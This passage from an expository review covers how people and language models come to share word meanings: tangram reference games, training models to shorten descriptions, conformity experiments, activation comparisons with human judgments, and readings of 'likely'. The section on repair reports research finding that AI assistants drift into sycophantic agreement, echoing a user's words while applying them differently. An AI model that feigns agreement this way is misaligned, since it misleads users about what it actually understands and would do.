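By the fourth round, the pair has a two-word name that might mean little to a stranger. A measure of reuse alone would not show this shortening, because a director who repeated all fifteen words every time would also score 100%.

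### What people do

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) reports the classic experiment. Eight pairs of Stanford students took part, with a screen between the partners and the same twelve tangrams on cards in front of each. The director described the figures in order, and the matcher arranged her cards in the same order. They did this six times and could talk as much as they liked.

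Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first trial and 8 in the sixth. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the fourth trial called it "the ice skater". The number of turns directors took per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Only 2% of the cards ended up in the wrong place, so accuracy had little room to improve.

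Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this as a process of acceptance, in which the director offers a description and the matcher either accepts it or asks for more. Matchers asked for more on 36% of placements in the first trial, but on only 3% in the last. Once both players have accepted a description, they can rely on it later. Krauss and Weinheimer had earlier found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could reply, which supports this account.

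A rival explanation is that directors say just enough to distinguish each card from the others remaining, which would explain why descriptions also got shorter within a trial as the cards ran out. But this predicts the same decline in every trial, whereas descriptions shrank by 4.6 words per position in the first trial and only 0.4 in the sixth. This evidence isn't decisive, because a description already down to eight words can't keep losing 4.6 words per position.

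Agreeing on names may also affect how people think about the figures. Poncelet-Romaneli, Glasman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning conceptual structure of referents through coordinated interaction*, had people rate the similarity of twelve tangrams before and after playing. The correlation between partners' ratings fell from 0.43 before the game to 0.35 afterwards, while the correlation between people who had played with someone else fell from 0.40 to 0.28. Partners' ratings therefore became less similar, but by a smaller amount than other people's. The study was exploratory and had fewer than twenty pairs.

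### Teaching models to shorten their descriptions

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024), an early test, found that models handling both text and images could understand a partner's increasingly short descriptions but didn't shorten their own by default. Heavy-handed prompting got some models, such as GPT-4, to do so. A later paper from the same group describes the models as near-human listeners, although accuracy varied a lot between models.

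Two studies from 2025 tried to train this behaviour into models. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) took examples from 2,000 television scripts, looking for things that characters mention again in fewer words. They trained two small models to prefer the longer expression for a first mention, when the listener can't yet know the short name, and the shorter one for a later mention.

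In a text-only game, the models had to describe everyday items, such as a dustpan, to another model, GPT-4o-mini, without naming them. Over six rounds, the trained version of Gemma shortened its messages by 26%, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and the trained version of Llama by 14%. The untrained models did not become more efficient, and their messages often got longer. Human speakers got down to 17.3 characters, excluding the 35.5% who kept changing their descriptions, many probably because they had misread the instructions. Long descriptions are therefore weak evidence that a speaker doesn't share a meaning with the listener.

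Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker model without human examples of shortening. In simulated games, the speaker wrote four descriptions of each target, and a listener model guessed the target from each one. The researchers trained the speaker to prefer the shortest successful description to any that were longer or failed.

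The researchers then had the trained model describe images to people. Over a game, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter while people's success rose by about 15%. For tangrams, descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this model's descriptions than to those of models without this training. Rewarding both success and brevity mattered. A model rewarded only for success was accurate, but its messages got 7% longer. When the researchers rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener did little better than chance.

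In both studies, the listener could only choose an item and couldn't ask questions or disagree. The results show that models can learn to use short names that a listener follows, but they don't show whether models can sort out a misunderstanding.

### When people and models take turns

In Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, the players swapped roles every turn. Each pair described ten tangrams five times, and the AI player was GPT-5:

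| Pair | Accuracy, first time | Accuracy, fifth time | Words per description, fifth time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

GPT-5 did well with a copy of itself and badly with people. One likely reason is that people mostly compared the figures to familiar things, while GPT-5 tended to describe the figures' geometry. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told GPT-5 to use comparisons and keep its messages short. Its messages to people then matched human ones in length, but pairs of a person and GPT-5 were still less accurate than human pairs and reused fewer words. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to interpret what they see in similar ways, as well as share a similar style.

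The copies of GPT-5 also had about twice the word overlap of human pairs by the end, but the measure favours speakers who never shorten their descriptions. It divides the number of words two descriptions share by the number of distinct words across both. When the imaginary director goes from "the hiker kneeling with the rucksack" to "the kneeling hiker", every word in the second description comes from the first, but the overlap is only 3/5.

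In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), players talked freely about twelve baskets over four rounds. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. When a person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower and didn't improve.

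Some of this happened because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which isn't a failure to share meanings. Zeng and colleagues had also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning so that it would reply quickly. With reasoning off, accuracy between two copies of the model fell from 92% to 77%, but it stayed between 83% and 100% in a few extra games with reasoning on. They didn't run any of these extra games with human partners, so we can't tell how much reasoning would have helped there.

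Two copies of one model can also use the same words without having agreed on them. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by building artificial pairs from rounds of two different games about the same tangram. Both speakers in an artificial pair had described the figure before, but not to each other. Among people, real partners shared more words than artificial ones, and the gap grew over time. For GPT-5, the overlap was very high in both real and artificial pairs, with no detectable difference. The copies evidently used similar words because they were the same model, rather than because of anything they had said to each other.

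### What agreement at the end of a conversation shows

If a director and a matcher settle on "kneeling hiker", they have established a shared use for that expression that they didn't have before, as the long first description shows. With a familiar word like "vehicle", it is easier to forget that a shared use can develop during the conversation, and to treat agreement at the end as evidence that the two parties meant the same thing all along.

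A measurer can avoid the mistake by testing both parties separately before and after they talk. For example, a resident and a model might agree on 12 of 20 borderline devices beforehand and 17 afterwards. If the same resident agrees on 13 with a copy of the model that has talked to somebody else, most of the improvement probably came from this particular conversation. It would be wrong to report that the model generally shares 17 of 20 verdicts with the resident, because a copy that starts a new conversation without a record of this one will probably agree on 12 again.

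### Adopting the words without the use

The main false positive in these tests occurs when a model adopts its partner's wording but applies it differently. Suppose the resident says mobility aids aren't vehicles. The model replies, "You're right, mobility aids aren't vehicles", but keeps the gate closed when a powered wheelchair arrives.

Something similar happened in the basket game. The AI matchers usually confirmed a description by repeating all of it, where a person would say "got it". Sometimes one asked a question, received a suitable answer and still chose the wrong basket. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a person who carries on with a conversation may also have misunderstood without noticing, or may be pretending to understand.

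In human conversation, speakers correct misunderstandings openly, a process called repair. In one of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's examples, a visitor says he is staying until Monday, the listener asks whether he means a week from tomorrow, and he confirms that he does. If the listener had accepted the statement without checking, the two might have left the conversation thinking of different Mondays.

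*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that AI assistants tend to skip this step. Alignment training rewards answers that people prefer, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. If a user talks about "fairness" and the assistant adopts the word, the two may still apply it differently, and easy agreement hides the difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to point out such differences, and to change position in response to new reasons or evidence, not because the user insists.

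They report low-quality repair in two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, but present this as a small illustration. They also acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a principled reason. Their distinction is still useful for measurement, because a model can apply a reason to other cases. If the resident says a scooter isn't a vehicle because it replaces walking, the model can work out what she would say about a wheelchair. Even a cooperative person would have to guess her answer if she only repeated that a scooter isn't a vehicle.

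### Conformity in word choice

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (October 2026) shows how readily current models adopt other speakers' words. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou gave six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, ten sentences with a missing word. For example, GPT-6 Luna most often completed the phrase "______ destruction of the rainforest" with "relentless".

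Each model first filled in each blank 100 times, which showed which words it preferred. It then chose between four words, 100 times on its own and 100 times after reading that other participants had all chosen a particular word. The participants were invented, and their word was the one that the model had chosen less often from the pair under comparison. With ten invented participants, the share of trials in which the model chose their word rose as follows:

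| The word the others chose | Average rise |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote by itself | 49 percentage points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, somewhat related in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 points |

All six models shifted in the first three situations, though the size of the shift varied a lot between them. Five invented participants had about as much influence as ten.

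These shifts aren't necessarily mistakes, because several words can complete a sentence well, and learning what other people chose is a reason to choose the same. Part of the effect may also come from seeing a word repeated, regardless of who supposedly said it. More importantly for shared meaning, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested which word a model picks, not which things it applies the word to. Their results show that a model's use of a partner's expression is weak evidence of agreement if the expression was already a plausible choice.

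The models in the study moved most towards answers that they already gave some of the time. If verdicts behave like word choices, which this experiment alone doesn't show, a conversation will most influence cases where the model was undecided, such as the mobility scooter. Those are also the cases where a measurer most needs to know what the model would have said without the conversation.

### Testing an apparent agreement with a new case

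To find out whether a model has adopted a use or only some words, the measurer can present a new case on which the two original uses would differ. She first has to work out what those uses were, from verdicts that each party gave separately before the conversation. Imagine that the resident had excluded anything that replaces walking from "vehicle", while the model had included everything with a motor and nothing else. They talk about the mobility scooter, and the model comes to agree that it isn't a vehicle. The measurer then asks about things that neither of them has mentioned:

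| New case | Resident's original use | Model's original use |
|---|---|---|
| Motorized walking frame | Not a vehicle | Vehicle |
| Pedal-powered delivery cart | Vehicle | Not a vehicle |
| Bus | Vehicle | Vehicle |

If the model calls the walking frame a vehicle and the cart not a vehicle, it has changed its answer about the scooter but not its use of the word. If it gives the resident's answer on both, it has probably learned her use of the word. The cart tests whether the model has merely become more likely to say "not a vehicle", and the bus tests whether it still gets clear cases right.

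Two cases are too few, since a model that guessed would get both right a quarter of the time. If the test has ten cases where the model's and the resident's original uses differ, a model that kept its old use would match her on none of them. A model that guessed would match her on nine or more only about 1% of the time.

The resident should answer the new questions separately as well, because her use of "vehicle" may have moved towards the model's during the conversation. If both now call the walking frame a vehicle, they may have settled on the model's original use of the word.

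The measurer should also vary who asks. A model might agree with the resident only because it is talking to her, so a second person could continue the same conversation and hint that the walking frame is a vehicle. If the model changes its verdict without being given a reason, the gate will open or close depending on who spoke last. Pairs of residents should take the same test, since people also defer to one another.

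## Where agreement in behaviour misleads, and what internal evidence adds

A measurer who knows how two parties use "vehicle" can easily find a case on which they would differ, but more often she knows only that they have agreed on every case so far. Suppose the residents and a model all call cars, buses and taxis vehicles. The residents may use the word for anything that carries people, while the model uses it for anything with a motor and wheels. They would agree on most traffic but disagree about a bicycle, which carries people without a motor, and an unmanned delivery robot, which has a motor and wheels but carries only parcels.

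### Choosing cases on which rival readings differ

Testing more buses wouldn't reveal which reading the model uses. Suppose the model gives the verdict that its reading requires 95% of the time. Both readings predict that it will call a bus a vehicle, so that verdict favours neither. Calling a bicycle a vehicle has a probability of 0.95 on the first reading and 0.05 on the second, so that verdict favours the first by 19 to 1. The same verdict on a rowing boat would raise this to 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, as long as the model's errors are independent.

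The measurer should therefore write down the readings she wants to tell apart before she chooses the cases. Here are four, with the verdicts that each predicts:

| Case | Carries people | Motorised, on wheels | Carries people, on wheels | Carries people, with a motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bicycle | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Motorboat | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Delivery robot | No | Yes | No | No |

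Asking about the bicycle and the motorboat is enough to separate all four readings, because each reading predicts a different pair of answers. Asking only about the delivery robot is less efficient, because a "yes" would leave one reading but a "no" would leave three. Asking about the bus would not separate any of the readings.

Pairs of cases that differ in one feature are also useful. If a model's verdict on a pedal cart changes when the measurer adds a motor to the description and changes nothing else, the motor caused the change. If the model gives different verdicts on a car and a bicycle, the reason is much harder to identify because the two differ in so many ways.

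She can find rival readings in dictionaries and in the residents' own explanations. She should also consider features that usually accompany vehicles in text and pictures, because a model may have learned one of those instead, as the image classifier did with the snow behind the wolves.

These tests rule out some readings but still leave more than one. If the model says yes to both the bicycle and the motorboat, "anything that carries people" is the only one of the four readings that fits. But "any machine that carries people" also fits, and the measurer would have to ask about a horse to tell the two apart. If the model says no to the horse, it might count only machines that take people somewhere, which she could test by asking about a Ferris wheel.

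A set of n yes-or-no cases has 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers, so five cases can sort readings into at most 32 groups. Anyone can invent more readings than that, for instance by adding an exception for an untested device. This is the practical form of Kripke's argument about "plus", and adding cases doesn't solve the problem. Extra cases can still rule out readings that someone has reason to suspect and that would cause trouble at the gate.

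### Consistent answers to the wrong question

A model that gives the same verdict on a device every time may be responding to something the measurer doesn't care about, such as the length of the description, rather than judging the device. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026), a September preprint by an independent researcher, tested for this in seven language models.

Huynh took the task from a board game. The player sees two lists of ten objects and knows which object from each list forms a pair. A partner sees the lists but doesn't know the pair. The player has to help the partner identify it by sending one description from a fixed menu not written for these objects.

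In one example, the pair is a grapefruit and a faucet, and the menu has six sizes, from a grain of sand to an aircraft carrier. Huynh used people's ratings of how big things are to calculate how well each description fits the pair, on a scale up to 1. "About the size of a football" fits best, at 1.00, and "about the size of a chicken egg" scores 0.58. But 468 of the study's 1,118 objects are in the football range and 231 are in the egg range, so a partner who hears "football" learns less about which pair it is than one who hears "chicken egg".

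If the partner starts with no idea, then after hearing a description

probability of the secret pair = fit to the secret pair / sum of the fits to all 100 possible pairs

Suppose the fits for "football" add up to 50 across the 100 pairs and those for "chicken egg" add up to 20. The partner would then give the grapefruit and faucet a probability of 1.00/50, or 2%, after hearing "football", and 0.58/20, or 2.9%, after hearing "chicken egg". A player who wants the most accurate description sends "football", while one who wants the most informative description sends "chicken egg".

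The two strategies usually choose the same description. Among 200,000 items that Huynh generated, they differed on about 38% of those about size and only 4% of those about how man-made the objects were. Huynh therefore built the final set of 1,000 items so that the strategies differ on half of them. The main results come from 125 of those 500, all about size.

Huynh first checked whether the models responded to the objects at all. Each item appeared twice, with its menu in a different order, and Huynh tested whether a model repeated its choice more often than its general preferences would produce. A model that picked "chicken egg" 93% of the time would repeat itself on about 87% of items whatever the objects were, so a high repeat rate alone would not show that it responded to them. Huynh ran the test with three methods of turning a model's probabilities into a choice, and all 21 combinations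 of model and method passed.

The second check was how informative the chosen descriptions were, where 0 is the least informative option on the menu and 1 the most:

| Chooser | Average score |
|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0.459 |
| The 21 combinations of model and method | 0.463 to 0.670 |
| Picks by comparing word vectors | 0.640 |
| Always picks the best-fitting description | 0.691 |
| Always picks the most informative description | 1.000 |

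Eight of the 21 combinations could not be distinguished from random choice. Five chose descriptions that fitted the pair worse than random ones would. Across all 21, the correlation between consistency and distance from random choice was only 0.30. One 8-billion-parameter model had one of the highest consistency scores, but its informativeness was only 0.022 above random.

So a model can respond reliably to an item without responding to what the test is about, and Huynh couldn't identify what these models were responding to. But six of the eight results that looked random came from the two models without instruction tuning. The largest tuned model scored between 0.65 and 0.67, close to the score of a player who always picks the best-fitting description. The study is therefore weak evidence that this problem is common in models people use. The eight results may also be slightly better than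 random, since 125 items are too few to rule that out. Huynh found consistent responses for only one of the four kinds of description, size.

Huynh has designed a matching task for people but has not yet collected the data. People may also look random on many of these items, and then a low score wouldn't distinguish models from them. The comparison with word vectors is already useful, because the word vectors use no reasoning about the partner and still beat 15 of the 21 combinations. A report of a model's score at the park gate should include what a random chooser and a very simple program would have scored on the same arrivals.

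### Comparing activations with human judgments

When two systems behave alike, researchers can look for differences inside them. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents a word as a long list of numbers called activations. To compare these with human judgments, researchers give the model the names of some items, record the activations at one layer, and calculate the distance between the lists for each pair of items. They can then correlate these distances with distances derived from people's judgments, as in representational similarity analysis. They can also use the model's distances to predict which of three items people will choose as the odd one out, by finding the closest pair and picking the remaining item.

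Brain recordings need an extra step, because no part of a model corresponds to a particular part of a brain. The researcher fits weights that convert the model's activations into predicted responses at each brain location, then compares the predictions with the recorded responses. She should compare them on items she didn't use to fit the weights, since otherwise a good match could come from fitting noise in the recordings.

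This could give an early hint about which of the two readings of "vehicle" a model uses. If its activations for "delivery robot" are close to those for "car", while those for "bicycle" are far from both, it may be grouping things by whether they have a motor. The measurer would then know to ask about bicycles.

*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) applied this kind of comparison to 40 German nouns. Its 40 participants judged 247 triplets each, covering all 9,880 possible triplets once. Any two nouns appear together in 38 triplets, so the researchers averaged 38 choices to estimate how similar people found them. The correlations between these estimates and the distances in five models ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, an early table of word vectors.

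Much of that agreement came from concreteness. A model that only separated concrete words like "table" from abstract ones like "justice" would match people fairly well, but we couldn't learn from that match how it relates bicycles to delivery robots, which are both concrete. The study also used each model's starting representation of a word, before the layers adjust it to fit the context, so GPT-2's low score doesn't show how its deeper layers organise the same nouns.

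*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* used activations that depend on context. The researchers gave Llama 3 a few examples of descriptions paired with words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They recorded the model's activations at the point where it had to supply the matching word. This avoids the ambiguity of a word like "bat", because a description picks out one of its meanings. The largest Llama 3 model produced the intended word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% of the time with 24.

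The researchers compared these activations with several kinds of human data. On a standard set of similarity ratings for 999 word pairs, the activations had a correlation of 0.776 with human ratings, compared with 0.464 for FastText's word vectors. The activations also predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 43.5% for FastText. Llama 3 therefore closed about 56% of the gap between guessing and the noise ceiling of about 68%, and FastText closed about 30%.

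The researchers also predicted people's ratings of particular properties, such as how fast or how large each animal is. The predictions correlated with these ratings at above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations of category and property they tested. The median correlation was 0.817. The weakest result was for how old items of clothing are.

The activations also predicted brain scans of three people looking at pictures of the same objects. The predictions worked across wide areas of the brain, even though the model had learned only from text. But in the areas that process the early stages of vision, a map based on people's similarity judgments explained more of the activity than Llama 3 did. Similarly, the model did worst in the odd-one-out task when people had chosen by colour or texture.

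These results are good evidence that a model can learn much of the human arrangement of concepts from text alone. They also show where the two arrangements differ, which a single behavioural score would not. But, like any comparison of distances, they don't show where the boundary of "vehicle" lies for people or for the model.

### Equal predictions from different patterns

An overall match with brain data can hide differences, just as an overall rate of agreement can. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) studied this in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, using magnetoencephalography, which detects the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They analysed recordings of one Mandarin speaker telling eight stories, about an hour in total, and of 22 people listening to them.

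Twenty other people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from the stories on ten scales. The scales included movement, emotion, socialness and animacy (roughly, how much a word suggests something alive). The researchers used the ratings to estimate how the speaker's brain responded to the words' meanings, then tested how well those estimates predicted the listeners' brain activity.

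Human ratings and all five models' ratings predicted listeners' brain activity better than random ratings did, with no significant difference in how well human and model ratings predicted it. But the predictions came from different patterns. Using information about both brain regions and timing, a program could distinguish the results based on human ratings from those based on each model's ratings. The differences were largest for animacy, emotion and socialness. Larger models generally overlapped more with people, but not on emotion.

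It isn't clear how much these differences matter for understanding. Models' and people's ratings were about equally good at predicting how well each listener understood the stories, accounting for 34% to 38% of the variation. A program may also pick up small differences reliably. The comparison used one speaker, whom the researchers chose from six for fluency, clarity and recording quality.

Hong and colleagues also collected internal evidence only from the people. For the models, they used ratings given on request and did not examine activations. The study is evidence that predictions can be equal even when the underlying structures differ, but it does not show what happens inside a model when it processes the word "vehicle".

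### Whether the matching structure drives the behaviour

Even when a model's activations match people's, they may play little part in its answers. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied this in four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They looked at attention heads, small components of each layer that pass information between words.

The models had to work out a relation from examples and apply it to a new word. After "hot → cold" and "big → small", for instance, the answer for "clean" should be "dirty". There were seven relations, including opposites, plurals and cause and effect. Each appeared as an open question in English, an open question in another language, and a multiple-choice question. With 50 prompts for each relation in each format, there were 1,050 in all.

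The researchers ranked the attention heads in two ways. First, they ranked them by how well each head's activations grouped the prompts by relation regardless of format, so that opposites in French were close to opposites in English. Second, they ranked them by how much each head affected the answer. To measure this effect, they mismatched the word pairs in the examples, as in "house → cold" and "eagle → small", then replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts. If the probability of the correct answer, "dirty", rose, the head helped to produce it.

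In all four models, the two rankings had no heads in common in their top five and at most four in their top twenty. A researcher who looked only at activations would have found components that stably represented "opposite" and might have concluded that they produced the answers, when other components were mostly responsible.

The stable heads did have some influence. In one test, a prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation, then gave the word "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding the combined output of the stable heads raised this probability by 35 to 54 percentage points, depending on the format of the prompts used to produce that output. Adding the combined output of the heads that drove the answers raised it by 56 points when the output came from open English questions, but output from multiple-choice questions mostly made the model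 produce an opening bracket. Across the tests, the stable heads generally had weaker but more consistent effects.

Opiełka and colleagues compared activations with the categories in their own design, not with human judgments, but the same gap could mislead someone who compares models with people. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* acknowledges that, when generating ordinary text, models may not use the representations it describes. A researcher who finds that a model places the mobility scooter close to the wheelchair should move the scooter's activations towards the moped's and see whether the verdict changes. If the model still opens the gate, she has probably not found what decides the verdict.

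### Which layer, and which measure of distance

A comparison of activations also depends on which part of the model the researcher chooses. Studdiford and colleagues give this as one reason for comparing 77 models by their answers instead. Models differ in their layers and attention heads, and no general method identifies which of these should correspond to human knowledge.

Reporting only the best-matching layer, as Linhardt and colleagues did, overstates the match. Researchers can correct for this by using half of the devices to choose the layer and the other half to calculate the correlation.

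The choice of measure can reverse which of two items counts as closer to a third. Suppose a layer represents a bicycle as (1, 1), a moped as (2, 2) and a mobility scooter as (1, 0). Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the bicycle scores 1 with the moped and 0.71 with the scooter. But by straight-line distance, the scooter is closer to the bicycle, at 1, than the moped is, at 1.41. Both calculations are correct, so the measurer should choose one in advance or report both.

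How a model arranges concepts also depends on the surrounding text. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, the arrangement Llama 3 formed after 120 examples had a correlation of 0.80 with the one it formed after a single example, and 0.97 with the one it formed after 24. A comparison based on one short prompt might therefore understate how closely a model matches people.

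Outside researchers can record activations only from models whose developers release the weights. For a closed commercial model, they have to rely on its answers and any internal evidence the developer publishes.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that familiar labels for a model's components hide differences between the model's concepts and ours. Researchers might, for instance, use the label "vehicle" for a component that responds strongly to cars, buses and taxis. The paper's example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues think the familiar name encourages people to assume that the unit tracks what people mean by sentiment, and that a new name, such as "sentiment"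 with a small M for "machine", would remind them to check.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words to teach models human concepts and to give people names for concepts that only a model has. They suggest that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was using a general pattern that people had not recognised when it made a move that surprised expert players in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. They also cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

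They assume, without trying to prove it, that people and machines have different concepts. To the objection that the difference will disappear as models improve, they reply that systems which surpass people will have concepts that people lack, so the gap is likely to widen. The evidence so far is mixed. Larger models matched people's ratings more closely in Hong and colleagues' study, though not on every scale. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* found that models which performed better arranged concepts more like one another, but that result compares models only with other models.

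Another objection is that existing words are enough, since people can always describe an unfamiliar concept at length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a description may always be possible but consider it too cumbersome. Someone who had to explain what a house was each time would struggle to talk about houseboats. This is a good reason to want short names, but if a description is always possible, people could understand a machine concept without one.

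Their method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents this word, using examples of responses that do and don't fit the intended concept, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when the word is absent. In a first test, the researchers asked Google's Gemma model in ordinary English for answers of several hundred words, and it never met the requested length. It met the length much more often when a trained word replaced "ensure" in the request.

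They also trained a word on answers that Gemma had scored highly, as a step towards learning what the model treats as good. When asked for extremely "good" answers in this new sense, Gemma wrote answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. The gap is small, partly because Gemma tends to score everything 4.

Later tests were more thorough. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven concepts in a small Gemma model. They then asked the model to describe each word or give synonyms, and put the description or synonym into the request in place of the word. The table shows how far each version moved the answers from the model's normal behaviour, at 0%, to that of the training examples, at 100%:

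| Concept | New word | Model's long description | Model's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words usually worked well, and so did most of the model's long descriptions of them, although nobody had trained it to describe the words. Researchers can use these descriptions to test a model's account of a concept by its effects. But the model described the word for wrong answers as one for incomplete, incoherent or meaningless answers, which would lead a reader to expect broken sentences instead of confident mistakes. The description still raised the score for wrongness, perhaps because an incomplete answer also counts as wrong. Two phrases can therefore have the same measured effect while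 expressing different concepts.

Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned from single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median reply of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, because people wouldn't normally use "lack" to mean "brief". However, a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should be short, so researchers would have to try the request on people before concluding that it works only on machines.

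The researchers chose all seven concepts themselves, so these tests mainly show that people can teach their own concepts to a model. To learn a model's concept of a vehicle, a measurer would need to reverse the test. They could train a new word on the model's verdicts about what counts as a vehicle, ask the model to describe the word, and give the description to people who haven't seen those verdicts. If these people can then predict whether the model will classify bicycles and delivery robots as vehicles, they have learned something about how it uses "vehicle". If only other models can make those predictions, people still don't know what the word means to the model.

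## Measuring one word both ways, with “likely” as the example

Finding out how a model uses "vehicle" takes a lot of work, partly because nobody can express the concept as a number. "Likely" is easier to measure. People and models can both say what percentage it stands for, and when a model calls a claim "likely", the measurer can check whether the claim is true. The result matters in practice because chatbots usually describe the risks of a treatment or an investment in words rather than numbers.

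### What percentage people give

People differ a good deal in the probability they assign to "likely". *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists results from a survey by Fagen-Ulmschneider, in which the median for "likely" was 70%, plus or minus 11.3 points. In an older study by Beyth-Marom, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. If a doctor means 55% by "likely" and her patient takes it to mean 85%, the patient has badly misunderstood her, even though both figures fall within that range.

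The average also depends on which studies the measurer chooses. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several studies into a table of 115 expressions, where "likely" averages 65.5%, based on 2,227 ratings. A model that answers 72% is 2 points above Fagen-Ulmschneider's median but 6.5 points above this average. The measurer should therefore collect her own human ratings.

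Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 Americans sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". Participants estimated, in steps of 5 points, how probable the speaker thought the event was. Across 14 expressions, two randomly chosen people gave the same answer only about 18% of the time. Someone who always gave the most popular answer would have matched other people about 28% of the time.

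### What percentage models give

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic published ratings of 11 expressions by 19 models. The models ranged from small open ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model for the probability that an event described by each expression would happen, from 0 (it definitely won't) to 100 (it definitely will). In a second version, they also asked for a short explanation. Each model answered each version ten times per expression. The human averages came from Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz's 1990 review of 20 studies.

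On average, the models put the words in the same order as people. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Models also gave higher numbers than people for both "likely" and "unlikely", by an average of about 5 points. The difference seemed to be smaller for positive words like "likely" than for negative ones, but the evidence for this was weak.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that models rank such expressions in the same order but assign them different exact probabilities. A gap of a few points between one model's "likely" and the human average is therefore not unusual.

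Asking for an explanation generally made each model's answers more consistent, but it didn't bring them closer to people's. It also caused some strange mistakes. For example, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often anyone would type the words in the prompt. Someone who averaged such answers without reading the explanations would think the model had misunderstood "almost certain".

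Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model's ratings were consistent in both directions. They gave a model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a word that described that probability, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. The error is the distance between the two numbers. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. Even a perfectly consistent model would have some error, because it has a limited set of words. With five evenly spaced words, each would cover 20 points, and the original number would be an average of 5 points from the middle of its word's range. The smallest possible average error with k evenly spaced words is 25/k.

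GPT-5.5's average error was 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6. Four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-5.4 nano, did worse than they would have by always answering 50. Comparing such a model's rating of "likely" with people's is of little use, because the model doesn't connect words with numbers in a stable way.

Petridis and colleagues warn that when a model calls side effects "unlikely", a patient may assume a lower probability than the model's own estimate. This would follow if models called an event "unlikely" when their estimate of its probability matched the percentage they give for the word, but the study didn't test whether they do.

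### How a model's beliefs affect its reading of the word

Petridis and colleagues presented each word without a statement, citing an earlier finding by Belem and colleagues that a model's own belief about a statement can distort its reading of the word. Belem and colleagues first used statements that a reader can't check, such as a claim that the speaker's boss has two pets, and then general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. The task was still to estimate what the speaker thought, so the truth of the statement shouldn't have affected the answer.

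The six best models gave numbers that were 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false, a much larger difference than people showed. With 400 further statements, the gap for nine of the ten models ranged from about 6 to 17 points. ChatGPT also wrote headlines for two passages that both described a conclusion as "probable". For the passage about human activity causing climate change, it wrote that scientists "conclude" this. For the passage about vaccination causing autism, it mentioned only a "possible link". It represented the same word differently in the two headlines, though an editor might prefer the second to be cautious.

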